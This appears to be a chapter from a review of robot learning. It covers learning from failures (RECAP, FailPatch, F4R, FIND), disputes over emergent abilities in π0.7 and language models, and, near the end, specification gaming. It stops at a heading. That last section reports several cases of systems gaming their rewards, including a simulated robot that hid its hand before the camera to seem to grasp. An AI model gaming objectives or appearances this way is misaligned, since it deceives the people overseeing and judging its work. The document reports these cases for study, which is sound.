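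Practice exposes a robot to the situations its own errors lead to. But a recording of a failure shows only what did not work. If the gripper closes beside a block, the recording does not contain the movement that would have picked the block up. Any method for learning from failures needs another source for the right action, such as a person's correction, a successful attempt or an earlier demonstration.

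### Rounds of practice and retraining

Amin and colleagues work at Physical Intelligence, and π∗0.6 is a VLA that they published in November 2025. Their training method, RECAP, combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and people's corrections in repeated rounds:

1. The robot attempts the task with its current policy, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, an operator watches and takes over when the robot goes wrong.
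2. A training program uses all the recordings of the task so far to train a value function, which estimates from the camera images and the instruction how much work is left.
3. The program uses these estimates to mark each recorded action as good or bad, and retrains the policy on all of them. The robot then returns to step 1 with the new policy.

Before the first round, the team carried out steps 2 and 3 on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and many kinds of robot. They then trained the policy on demonstrations of the one task it would practise.

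### From one verdict to a score for every second

People give only one verdict for a whole attempt, which may last several minutes. RECAP turns it into a reward for each step:

- −1 for every step before the last;
- 0 for the last step if the attempt succeeded;
- a large negative number for the last step if it failed.

The total reward for a successful attempt is the negative of the number of steps it took, so a fast success scores better than a slow one. A failure scores very badly regardless of its length.

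If success is certain, the value function's estimate, V, is minus the number of steps left. If the robot might still fail, the estimate is lower, because it is an average over the possible endings. RECAP calculates the advantage of an action from the next 50 steps:

advantage = reward over the next 50 steps + V after 50 steps − V now

The robot receives 50 commands a second, so this covers the next second. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the robot has just lifted a shirt out of a basket and the value function predicts 3,000 more steps, so V is −3,000.

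| What happens in the next second | Reward | V afterwards | Advantage | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot drops the shirt back into the basket | −50 | −3,600 | −650 | Negative |
| The robot continues at the expected pace | −50 | −2,950 | 0 | Negative |
| The shirt opens out as it reaches the table, which saves some flattening | −50 | −2,800 | +150 | Positive |

In the first row, the sum is −50 − 3,600 + 3,000 = −650. The drop gets this mark even if the robot picks the shirt up again and the attempt succeeds. A failed attempt can also contain many positive actions before things go wrong.

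The second row is negative because an action counts as positive only if it exceeds a threshold, which is +20 in the example. The team set the threshold separately for each task, generally so that about 40 per cent of the actions in the robot's attempts counted as positive. "Negative" therefore covers ordinary progress as well as mistakes. For folding T-shirts and shorts, the policy trained on demonstrations was reliable but slow, so the team counted only about 10 per cent of actions as positive, which favoured the faster ones.

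Operators' corrections always count as positive, on the assumption that experts make good corrections. The accuracy of the other marks depends on the value function. If a poor grip causes a drop three seconds later, the program will mark the grip as negative only if the value function can already identify it as poor from the camera images.

### Training on everything, asking for the best

RECAP keeps the failures in its training data. During training, the policy receives the camera images, the instruction and a text label for the action, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", and learns to reproduce the action that the robot or the operator took. When the robot is at work, the label is always "Advantage: positive".

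Suppose the recordings include 100 lifts of a shirt from the same position, 20 by the collar and 80 by a sleeve. The program has marked 16 of the collar lifts and 24 of the sleeve lifts as positive. A policy that copied all the recordings would choose the collar 20 per cent of the time. A policy given the text "Advantage: positive" would choose it 40 per cent of the time, because 16 of the 40 positive lifts were by the collar. The next round then produces more collar lifts to learn from.

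The team can strengthen this preference without more training. They leave out the text in 30 per cent of the training examples, so the policy also learns how likely each action is without a mark. They can then choose actions in proportion to

P(action) × [P(action | positive) ÷ P(action)]^β

A β of 1 gives the 40 per cent above, and a β of 2 raises it to 64 per cent. High β values can make the robot's movements too aggressive, so the team mainly relied on the threshold and used a β of 1 by default.

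In the shirt example, a program that deleted the 60 negative lifts would also arrive at 40 per cent. Keeping them is still useful because a neural network uses the same parameters for all situations, so even a bad lift can teach it something about how arms and cloth move. The value function also needs examples of failures to learn to recognise them.

Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with two other ways of using the same recordings from the T-shirt and shorts task. The first, advantage-weighted regression, gives bad actions very little weight in training. It reached a reasonable success rate, but the robot worked much more slowly. The second, a version of PPO, limits each change to the policy. It was stable only when those changes were very small, and it performed worse than RECAP. These results support keeping bad actions in training, though they come from one task and the team built both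 alternatives itself.

### Laundry, espresso and boxes

The team tested RECAP on a robot with two arms and three cameras. "Corrected" attempts in the table are those in which an operator took over at some point.

| Task | Time limit | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Take a T-shirt or a pair of shorts from a basket, fold it and stack it | 200 seconds | Two rounds of 300 attempts, none corrected |
| Fold any of 11 kinds of laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | 450 unaided and 287 corrected attempts |
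| Make a double espresso with a commercial machine | 200 seconds | One round of 414 unaided and 429 corrected attempts |
| Fold a cardboard box, label it and put it in a crate | 600 seconds | Two rounds, each of 600 unaided and 360 corrected attempts |

For the varied laundry and the espresso, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model after it had trained on demonstrations of the task but before it practised. The final success rates were above 90 per cent for every task except the varied laundry. With the boxes, the robot managed the folding and the labelling about 90 per cent of the time, and most failures were attempts that ran out of time.

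The number of boxes per hour fell after the first round of practice, then rose to twice its starting level after the second. For T-shirts and shorts, the success rate had little room to improve, but successes per hour rose by 50 per cent over two rounds.

Folding T-shirts and shorts is also the best evidence that the robot can improve without being shown what to do, because operators made no corrections during that task. In the other tasks, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the robot's own attempts and how much came from corrections. Amin and colleagues think corrections mainly help with large mistakes. Taking over disrupts the attempt, and even experts correct inconsistently and cannot easily teach the robot to be faster. Once the robot folded T-shirts almost as fast as the people who had demonstrated the task, it became hard to correct at all.

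The company also ran the espresso robot for 13 hours, and had a robot fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. These long runs make the success rates more believable, but the company chose the tasks, ran the trials and organised the scoring, so independent tests would be more convincing.

### Removing one particular fault

A developer may want to correct one recurring mistake without changing the rest of a robot's behaviour. To test whether this was possible, the team laid an orange T-shirt flat on the table in a position from which the robot often folded it incorrectly. An attempt counted as a success only if the collar ended up centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

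Amin and colleagues write that the robot learned this without any corrections, but their appendix lists 280 and 378 corrected attempts for the same experiment, along with about 1,000 unaided ones. If the training included these corrections, operators had stepped in several hundred times to show the robot what to do. The experiment is good evidence that RECAP can remove a fault with about 1,200 to 1,700 attempts. It is less clear whether the robot could have done so alone, and the test used one shirt in one starting position.

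### Starting each round from the same model

Each round's policy collects the recordings for the next round. The team then goes back to the pretrained model and trains it on the whole collection of recordings, rather than continuing from the latest policy, and does the same with the value function. They found that this helped to avoid drift, in which unwanted changes build up from round to round. They think continuing from the latest model might also work.

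Only the recordings therefore accumulate from round to round. The policy does not change between rounds, so a robot that drops a shirt at ten o'clock is just as likely to drop it the same way at eleven. Restarting training each round also makes a bad round easier to undo, because developers can leave out its recordings and train again.

The method has little ability to find entirely new solutions, because it depends on random variation in the robot's movements and on operators' corrections to produce something better than usual. If the robot always grips a jar by its lid and no operator shows it another grip, the recordings contain no better grip to mark as positive. The team considers this reasonable when the policy already acts sensibly, as it does after training on demonstrations. The company's later model π0.7 also uses labelled mistakes.

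### Finding where an attempt went wrong

A failed attempt usually starts well, so training a robot to treat the whole attempt as bad will teach it to avoid good opening movements. In the FailPatch study, a VLA succeeded in 49.5 per cent of attempts at four long simulated tasks. The team trained it further on successful and failed attempts, with a text label for success or failure on every action. When they labelled every action with the result of the whole attempt, the success rate fell to 40.75 per cent. When they labelled a failed attempt as bad only from the point where it began to fail, the rate was 46 per cent, still lower than before the extra training.

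The team used GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to go through the camera images in order and mark where each failure began. In 200 simulated failures, the model and a person placed their marks within one block of commands of each other in 80 per cent of cases, and within two blocks in 95 per cent.

FailPatch uses these marks differently from the text labels. It leaves the VLA's parameters unchanged and adds eight small networks, each of which can alter the VLA's internal signals just before they become movements. Another small network chooses one of the eight or, most of the time, none. The eight networks learn from demonstrations which changes lead to sensible movements. The choosing network learns from the recorded attempts when to make a change, and training on these attempts also pushes the signals that precede failure toward those recorded in successful attempts. The added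 networks amount to about 0.5 per cent of the model's parameters and took about three hours to train. They raised the success rate on the four simulated tasks to 60.5 per cent.

Yu and colleagues had a physical two-armed robot order blocks, stack bowls and fold a dishcloth, with 30 trials of each task. The original VLA succeeded in 37 of 90 trials, the patched VLA in 52, and a VLA given ordinary extra training on demonstrations in 41. The patched VLA's gain over the original is probably real, but its lead over the VLA with extra training could be due to chance.

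Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Forward*, avoid marking the start of a failure altogether. They give the VLA a second network for producing movements and train it only on failed attempts. A VLA of this kind starts from random numbers and refines them into a movement in several steps. At each step, both networks propose a change, and the program pushes the movement away from the failure network's proposal with a strength of

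α × (1 − cos θ)

Here θ is the angle between the two proposals and α is a constant. While the arm reaches for a cube, successful and failed attempts look much the same, so θ is close to zero and there is hardly any push. If the failure network and the other network then propose different movements, θ grows and so does the push. If α is too large, the robot succeeds less often. In a simulated task with cubes, success fell from 84.7 to 76 per cent when the team raised α from 1 to 5.

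A physical arm running this system had to pick up a yellow cube from five positions, ten times from each. It succeeded in 25 of 50 trials with the failure network's push switched off and in 46 with it on. The rest of the model was the same, so the failure network probably caused the improvement. The effect is large for such a small test, but picking up one cube is a simple task, and most of the team's other results come from simulation.

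### Rebuilding failures in simulation

Developers can also recreate a real failure in simulation and let the robot practise it there. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *F4R*, built a system that does this for failures on a tabletop. The first author is a different Yu from FailPatch's, though several people worked on both. F4R works in four steps:

1. A vision-language model looks at images from a failed attempt and identifies the first thing that went wrong and its probable cause, such as the angle of a drawer.
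2. The robot photographs the objects with the camera on its wrist. A program turns the pictures into three-dimensional models and places them in a simulated copy of the table.
3. The program creates many versions of the scene. It varies the conditions that it has linked to the failure, and leaves the others as they were.
4. Another program adapts old successful recordings to these scenes and keeps the versions that succeed in simulation. The VLA trains on them together with the original demonstrations, then practises in the same scenes by reinforcement learning.

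The team tested four tasks on a physical arm, running each 20 times in familiar conditions and 20 times in conditions that had caused failures. They compared F4R with an hour of new demonstrations aimed at the failures, and with a similar simulation method that varied the scene broadly, as ordinary domain randomisation does. The table shows successes out of 80.

| Training | Familiar conditions | Conditions that had caused failures |
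|---|---|---|
| Original VLA | 50 | 21 |
| New demonstrations of the difficult cases | 73 | 57 |
| Simulation with broad variation | 70 | 62 |
| F4R | 75 | 72 |

In familiar conditions, the three kinds of retraining did about equally well. In the difficult conditions, F4R's lead over new demonstrations was larger than chance would likely produce, but its lead over broad variation is less certain. The original VLA never put a block in a drawer that stood at an unfamiliar angle, but after F4R the robot did so in 17 of 20 trials.

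In another of the team's tests, the robot learned little from its failures alone. When the team left out the adapted recordings and had the VLA learn in the rebuilt scenes mainly by trial and error, it succeeded in only 26 of 80 trials in the difficult conditions, compared with 21 before any retraining. The robot received a reward only for completing the task, and it hardly ever did so by chance. With the adapted recordings but no reinforcement learning, it succeeded in 67. Most of the improvement therefore came from recordings of earlier successes, which a program had adapted to the new failures.

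The diagnosis also determines what the program varies. In a separate test on 80 recordings, GPT-5.5 correctly identified both the stage and the cause of the failure in 69 on the first try. Most of the recordings it still got wrong on the second try involved a slightly shifted camera, and the rest involved a change in lighting.

Yu and colleagues also repeated the whole cycle three times for two tasks. Success at stacking bowls rose from 30 per cent to 80, then 90, then 95. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the last two gains were only two more successes and then one, which could easily be luck. When picking fruit, the robot reached 100 per cent after the first cycle and stayed there, so the later cycles did no visible harm.

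### A robot that runs its own practice

A robot that practises stacking cubes has to start each attempt with unstacked cubes, and usually a person resets them. Restoring a scattered scene can be harder than the task itself, so building a robot that can tidy up after any failure doesn't solve the problem. In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead let the robot choose a task that suits the current scene. If the cubes are stacked, it can practise taking the top one off.

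Their system, FIND, worked with eight tasks in four pairs that undo each other, such as opening and closing a drawer. A vision-language model identifies which tasks are possible given the current state of the table. The program then picks one of these at random, weighting each by 1 minus the robot's success rate over its last 20 attempts at that task. If the robot can either open the drawer, with a 90 per cent success rate, or stack the cubes, with a 40 per cent success rate, the weights are 0.1 and 0.6, so it practises stacking six times as often. A minimum weight ensures that the robot occasionally repeats tasks it has mastered, so that the program can detect any drop in performance.

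After each attempt, the vision-language model compares pictures from before and after to determine whether the attempt succeeded. The result is the reward for reinforcement learning. The VLA stays frozen while a small network learns to add a limited correction to its commands. Another network estimates whether the corrected command will work better than the original. If the estimated improvement is too small, the arm follows the VLA's command unchanged.

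Average success rose from 55 to 71.9 per cent across five separate runs. People judged the final results over 20 attempts per task in each run, or 800 in total, far more than in the other 2026 experiments on physical robots. The improvement is smaller than F4R's, but the robot practised with much less help.

The automatic judge seems to have been reliable. Fang and colleagues tested five vision-language models on 100 pairs of pictures and chose GPT-5.6 Terra, whose verdicts matched people's every time. Its true accuracy may be slightly lower, because they chose it partly for its score on these same pictures. At the end of training, its verdicts put the robot's success rate at 70.4 per cent, close to the figure from people's judgements. A judge that was too generous would have produced a higher figure and rewarded the robot for failing.

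In one six-hour run, which Fang and colleagues describe as representative, the robot made 456 attempts, and people had to rearrange the objects 30 times. They did so 21 times because the robot had dropped something in an awkward position, 7 times because objects had become hard to separate, and twice because something had ended up out of reach. People had to step in every 12 minutes on average, and the longest stretch without an interruption was 48 minutes. The method also depends on tasks that can be undone, such as hanging a mug on a stand, which rules out tasks like making espresso.

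### How much of the learning is the robot's own?

RECAP depends on people the most. People judge every attempt, put the objects back and make the corrections, and more than half of the recorded espresso attempts included a correction. Its developers also collect the recordings, start the training and put the new policy on the robot. For espresso, it would be more accurate to say that engineers retrain the robot on its mistakes and people's corrections. "Learns from its own mistakes" fits the T-shirts and shorts better, because the robot produced all the new movements in that task, although people still decided which attempts had succeeded.

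The F4R team describes its whole cycle as automatic, except that a person films the workspace once with a phone. That description leaves out the demonstrations that people recorded beforehand, which supply most of the correct actions. FIND also started with 50 demonstrations of each of its eight tasks, and people wrote the list of tasks.

FIND involves the least human approval of updates. With RECAP, training ends before the new policy goes onto the robot, so people can test it first. In FIND, the small correcting network learns while the robot works, and the robot switches to the latest version as practice continues, without anyone approving each one. The only checks are the network that compares each corrected command with the original, the limit on the size of the corrections, and periodic tests run by people.

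## Are the new abilities of large robot models emergent?

π0.7 is a VLA that Physical Intelligence published in April 2026. It can do some tasks for which nobody collected demonstrations, and the company calls these abilities emergent. That is fair in the plain sense that nobody programmed them or trained the model specifically for them. It is much less clear how far the model combines skills in new ways and how far it repeats something close to its training data. Outside tests of an older model, π0.5, suggest that VLAs manage many new combinations of familiar steps but often fail with new kinds of object.

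### Labels for speed, quality and mistakes

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a network with about 5 billion parameters. Its training data included demonstrations on many kinds of robot, videos of people doing tasks, material from the web, and attempts by earlier models, among them the practice attempts of π∗0.6. Many of the recordings show slow, clumsy or failed work. A policy that simply imitated all of them would end up with a blend of good and bad technique, so the team added three labels:

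- speed, which is the length of the whole attempt, rounded to the nearest 500 steps;
- quality, a score from 1 to 5 that people assign;
- mistake, which people mark as true for any part of a recording in which the robot goes wrong, for example by missing an object.

As with RECAP's "positive" label, the policy trains on both good and bad work, but the prompt specifies only good work when the robot is in use. It always specifies quality 5, no mistakes, and a speed that only about 15 per cent of the recordings of that task exceeded.

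The prompt can also contain subgoal images, which show what the cameras should see a few seconds later. For example, a picture of the gripper on the handle shows how to grip it, which the instruction "Open the fridge door" doesn't specify. A separate image generator with 14 billion parameters produces a new set of these images at least every four seconds during the task. The generator started from a model trained on web images and videos, so it can contribute knowledge that no robot recording contains.

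### More data, including worse data

To test the labels, the team ranked demonstrations of folding T-shirts and shorts by quality and speed. They trained models on the best 30 per cent, the best 50 per cent, the best 80 per cent and all of them, each time with and without labels. With labels, performance kept improving as the dataset grew, although the average demonstration got worse, whereas without them, adding the worse demonstrations could lower performance. The team trained only one model for each of the eight combinations and tested only one task, so small differences may be due to chance, but a second comparison also favoured the labels. On the laundry, espresso and box tasks that π∗0.6 had practised, π0.7 did worse when the team left out either the labels or the earlier models' attempts. With both, a single π0.7 model matched the separately trained versions of π∗0.6 and was faster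 with the boxes and the varied laundry.

To test the effect of variety, the team also trained one model without the fifth of the robot data that had the most varied tasks and, for comparison, another without a random fifth. The model without the varied data did much worse on short tasks that were new to it. Ai and colleagues conclude that variety in the data helps π0.7 generalise. But the varied fifth is also the most likely to contain recordings that resemble the new tasks, so the same result would appear if the model depended on close matches.

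### Folding shirts with unfamiliar arms

Physical Intelligence had recorded most of its laundry folding on a robot with two light arms. The team then used π0.7 to control a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier. The training data included other tasks on these arms, but no laundry. With the help of subgoal images, the robot folded a T-shirt in 80 per cent of trials.

Ten people also steered the UR5e arms through the task. They had an average of 375 hours of experience with various robots, but had never folded a shirt with this one. They succeeded in 80.6 per cent of trials. Each made three attempts, and 30 attempts can't produce exactly 80.6 per cent, so the count or the rate must be slightly off. Ai and colleagues do not give the number of robot trials. With so few human trials, the operators' true success rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. The results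 are comparable, but they hardly prove that the robot and the operators were equally good.

The way the robot gripped the shirt is more interesting. On the light robot, operators often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms better. This grasp is emergent by the robot builders' criterion, since nobody described it or demonstrated it for laundry on those arms. But π0.7 may have learned how these arms usually pick things up from UR5e recordings of other tasks, such as putting a pouch into a backpack. It would then have combined the folding sequence of one robot with the usual grip of another, which is new but less than inventing a grasp.

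### Talking a robot through a task

From a simple instruction, the robot could do some short new tasks, such as pressing the plunger of a French press or wiping a pair of headphones, but not longer ones. When the team asked for a sweet potato in an air fryer, the robot completed part of the task after a few false starts but did not finish, according to *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence's announcement of the model.

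The robot did much better when a person coached it with one instruction at a time, such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". π0.5 and π0.6 followed such coaching poorly. The team then used the coaches' instructions to train another network to choose the next instruction based on the camera images. The robot did five new tasks about as well with this network as with a human coach, and nobody had to steer its arms to teach it.

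Kirsh listed taking advice among the things that a purely reactive robot cannot do, and π0.7 can do it to some extent. But the coach worked out which steps the task needed and in what order, so the new combination came partly from a person. Clubic's *Cette IA permettrait aux robots d'exécuter des tâches qu'ils n'ont jamais apprises* also reports that the researchers raised the success rate on one task by rephrasing the instructions, without changing the model. An ordinary user who tries only one wording might get a worse result.

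### The bottle in the air fryer

π0.7 is less reliable on new tasks than on familiar ones. Ai and colleagues put its success rate at 60 to 80 per cent for unseen tasks or unseen combinations of task and robot, and often above 90 per cent for tasks in the training data. They also acknowledge that they cannot say for certain which tasks are unseen. They kept the robots' own attempts at the generalisation tests out of the training data, but the rest is so large that a similar movement may occur somewhere under another label or as part of another task.

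Physical Intelligence's air fryer example illustrates the problem. After a long search, the company found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, and others in DROID, a public dataset recorded with a different type of arm. It said that these looked quite different from what its robot did. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in the DROID video, the arm opens an air fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside. Apart from using a sweet potato instead of a bottle, little of the company's task is new except the robot and the kitchen. This considerably weakens the company's best-known example as evidence of emergence, but it doesn't show that the model was only replaying the bottle recording, because a model that could do that should not have needed a coach to finish.

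Ai and colleagues reply that "remixing" familiar skills is the essence of compositional generalisation, the ability to combine known parts in new ways, and that users benefit either way. Users do benefit when their task works, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to know whether the next task will work. With 20 objects and 10 places to put them, there are 200 possible tasks. A robot that needs a close match for each task needs demonstrations of nearly all 200. A robot that can combine objects and places freely might need only 20 well-chosen demonstrations, one for each object, with every place used twice.

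### Sudden abilities in language models

Researchers have argued about the word "emergent" before, over language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For instance, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, but the score jumped at that size.

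In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers keep score. If an answer counts only when every part of it is correct, steady progress can look sudden. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) gives xⁿ as a simple example of such a measure. If x is the chance of getting one step right, and errors are independent, xⁿ is the chance of getting n steps right in a row. For a task with ten steps:

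| Each step right | All ten steps right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 100% | 100% |

Per-step performance improves by ten points from each row to the next. But a researcher who ran 50 trials at each level and counted only perfect results would probably see almost none in the first three rows, then a steep rise. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts that most of the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and his co-authors plotted smoother measures, although Schaeffer's team accepted that some could be real.

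Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six tasks, they found that small models gradually assigned more probability to the correct answer while their scores stayed flat. They thought the explanation was incomplete because jumps also occurred in multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long answer to be entirely correct.

Later work mostly supports a mixed verdict. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), object that some smooth measures miss the ability they are meant to track. Suppose a small model gives each of four possible answers a probability of 10 per cent and the remaining 60 per cent to irrelevant text, while a larger model gives each answer 25 per cent. The correct answer has become more probable, but the larger model still can't tell it from the wrong ones. Du and colleagues still find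 a threshold when they use measures they consider suitable. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares training runs that differ only in their random starting point. The results fall into two clusters, one good and one bad, even on a continuous measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, concludes that the choice of measure explains some of the reported cases but not all.

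For robots, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, because users need the whole task done. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the same point about AI in general and adds that researchers may find the measure that shows smooth improvement only after the jump has surprised them.

The dispute bears on π0.7 only indirectly. Ai and colleagues did not train the model in several sizes, so they can't plot performance against size and look for a sudden jump. They compared it with π0.5 and π0.6, which also differ from it in their data and prompts. They also gave partial credit for many tasks, such as one point out of four for opening the air fryer. They call a skill "emergent" if it had no training data of its own, and changing how performance is measured can't settle whether such data existed.

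The same question arises with GEN-1.5, a robot model that the company Generalist announced in August 2026. A person demonstrates a task once, for 3 to 12 seconds, with a pair of hand-held grippers. The robot then attempts the task with the objects in new positions, without any change to the model's parameters. According to Li (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, the company compares this with GPT-3, which could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. But the company also describes the demonstration as reminding the model of something it can almost do already, which would fit recall just as well.

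### Tests by outsiders

Other researchers have tested π0.5 more strictly than anyone seems to have tested π0.7. In *MESA*, Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained seven models on the same 7,000 simulated demonstrations of 70 single-arm tasks, then changed one thing at a time. Every scene contained several objects the robot could move, so it had to follow the instruction to succeed. The team also recorded when a robot completed a task other than the one instructed. π0.5 performed best of the seven models.

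| Test of π0.5 | Success | Share of completed tasks that were the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Trained tasks | 62.8% | 87.6% |
| Objects on the other side of the table | 68.6% | 84.5% |
| New examples of familiar objects | 55.4% | 76.9% |
| New combinations of familiar steps | 46.7% | 81.5% |
| New kinds of object | 26.4% | 44.1% |

The success rates are not exactly comparable because each test used a different selection of tasks. Some of the new combinations were also longer than the trained tasks, which alone would lower success. Even so, a success rate of 46.7 per cent over about a thousand trials is good evidence of some ability to combine steps. With new kinds of object, the last column implies that the robot completed the wrong task in about a third of trials, more often than it completed the right one. Its movements were often good enough but applied to the wrong thing.

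Wilcox and colleagues also compared π0 with a nearly identical model that had not trained on robot data before the test. On new combinations of skills, π0 was clearly better with one arm (27.5 against 17.7 per cent), but hardly better with two (18.4 against 17.9). Training on many earlier robot recordings therefore does not necessarily make a model better at combining skills. All the tests were in simulation, although the ranking of the models broadly matched one from physical robots.

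Other tests suggest that the result depends heavily on how far the task departs from the training data. In *VLA-GAUGE* (2026), average scores outside the training conditions were in single digits for all six capabilities tested. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026), which introduces a competing system, reports that π0.5's success rate fell from 28.0 to 15.2 per cent when the instructions were vague.

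General-purpose models have the opposite weakness. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, with π0.5 on ten simulated tasks for which neither had training data. Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 trials when it controlled the arm directly, and π0.5 succeeded in 18. But on RoboDojo, a broader set of tasks, *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports an average of only 22.5 per cent for Astra. That was about three points more than the best public robot policy, but Astra never managed to insert tubes, which one of the public policies did in 59 per cent of trials. Together with the MESA results, this suggests that VLAs have more trouble working out what a new instruction refers to than making the movements.

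### How to tell composition from recall

The most direct test would be to remove the recordings closest to the new task and train the model again. If Physical Intelligence removed every recording of an air fryer, including the one with the bottle, and π0.7 could still load the air fryer, the model could not be recalling those recordings. Removing the most varied fifth of the data was too broad to test this. A targeted test would be expensive for a model of this size, and the search for recordings to remove would have to compare movements as well as labels, or it would miss a similar drawer labelled as something else.

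An easier test uses a small set of known pairings. A robot that has learned to put the cup on the tray and the block in the box should also be able to put the cup in the box. *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (2026) describes such a test for a physical arm, with 5 pairings from the training data, 8 new pairings of the same parts, and 2 with an unfamiliar object, each in 10 layouts. Equal success on old and new pairings would be strong evidence of composition, while a large drop on the new ones would suggest that the robot had learned each pairing as a unit.

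A task can also reverse a habit from the training data, so that recall leads to the wrong action. In the recordings of a table being cleared, dirty dishes always go into a tub and rubbish into the bin. Ai and colleagues asked for the reverse, and π0.7 did much better than the earlier models. In a similar test, the robot had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, but the team had only recorded the opposite direction. The subgoal images were critical in this test, so much of the success was due to the image generator. These reversals are better evidence of composition than the air fryer task, because copying a close match in the data would have made the robot fail.

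Outsiders should choose the tasks and wordings after training has ended, and run enough trials on physical robots. *RoboDojo* (2026) describes a suitable scale, with 180 trials per policy on 18 tasks and experienced human operators for comparison. Physical Intelligence began offering its latest models to outside developers in October 2026 (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Developers with access could try new pairings and reversals, but only the company can remove recordings from the original training data.

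## What goes wrong when a system finds its own way to a goal?

A robot can earn a high score without doing what its makers wanted if the score measures the wrong thing. Even with a correct score, it can learn a habit that matches the goal in training but fails when its surroundings change. Retraining it on one task can also damage or alter behaviour that already worked. Developers have remedies for all these problems, but most work only after somebody has noticed what the robot is doing wrong.

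### Falling instead of walking

Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Reinforcement learning researchers often call it reward hacking. It is also common in artificial evolution. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects accounts of it from the researchers who ran the experiments.

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks. He wanted them to walk, so he scored their average speed over the ground during a ten-second life. Evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, because a tall body moves fast as it falls and the score did not require steps. Some creatures added a somersault to get further. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature collapse before the scoring began.

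Peter Krcah had more trouble evolving creatures that could jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into towers that never moved. He then scored how far the creature's lowest block rose above the ground, and evolution produced a long pole with a heavy head. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Some of these creatures scored almost ten times better than the earlier jumpers, and Krcah discovered the trick only when he watched them.

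Other exploits depend on errors in the simulator, as box surfing did in hide-and-seek. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved controllers to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and scored them on how little force they put on the plane and pilot. Controllers with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They braked so violently that the force became too large for the computer to store, and the number rolled over to zero.

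### A score that ranks two behaviours the wrong way round

Engineers often score a proxy, which is something easier to measure than what they want. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, simulated cars merging onto a highway. A learned policy controlled the merging cars, and a model of human drivers controlled the rest. The aim was a short average journey time, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars.

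These two measures usually agree. But suppose, using invented numbers, that ten cars are driving along a 3 km stretch of highway and one car is waiting on the ramp. If the waiting car merges, the others have to slow down.

| Behaviour of the ramp car | Speed of the ten highway cars | Speed of the ramp car | Average speed | Average journey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges | 25 m/s | 25 m/s | 25 m/s | 120 seconds |
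| Stops on the ramp for the whole ten-minute simulation | 30 m/s | 0 m/s | 27.3 m/s | At least 145 seconds |

The reward favours stopping a car on the ramp over letting it merge, because the ten faster cars raise the average speed by more than the stationary one lowers it. Judged by journey times, merging is better. In the experiment, small neural networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop the cars on the ramp.

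Pan and colleagues tried nine flawed rewards in four simulations and varied network size by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand. With five of the rewards, stronger policies did worse on the true objective, and with four of those five the drop was abrupt. A developer who tested only a small network would have had little warning. In most cases the flawed reward was also strongly correlated with the true objective, so checking the correlation would not have revealed the problem either.

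A flawed reward doesn't always become more harmful as the policy improves. In one video game, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting, although the true objective was the game's score. Larger networks flew better and scored higher on both the flawed reward and the true objective. The researchers chose the flaws themselves, so five failures out of nine is weak evidence of how often real rewards fail.

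### A hand in front of the camera

If nobody can write down a good score, people can judge the behaviour instead. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people two clips of a simulated robot, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network learned a reward from their answers. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring clip A to clip B is

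e^(R_A) ÷ (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

where R_A and R_B are the total rewards that the network predicts for the clips. If R_A is 2 and R_B is 1, it predicts that people will choose A 73 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the answers. Meanwhile the robot's policy learns from the predicted rewards, and people judge new clips of its behaviour.

A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 answers, which took one person less than an hour to give. But people can judge only what the camera shows them. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The developers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

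Christiano and colleagues also found that people have to keep judging clips throughout training. If the reward network stops learning, its weaknesses remain, and the policy can learn to exploit them. When the resulting odd behaviour appears in the clips, people's new judgements can correct the network.

### Opening the wrong drawer

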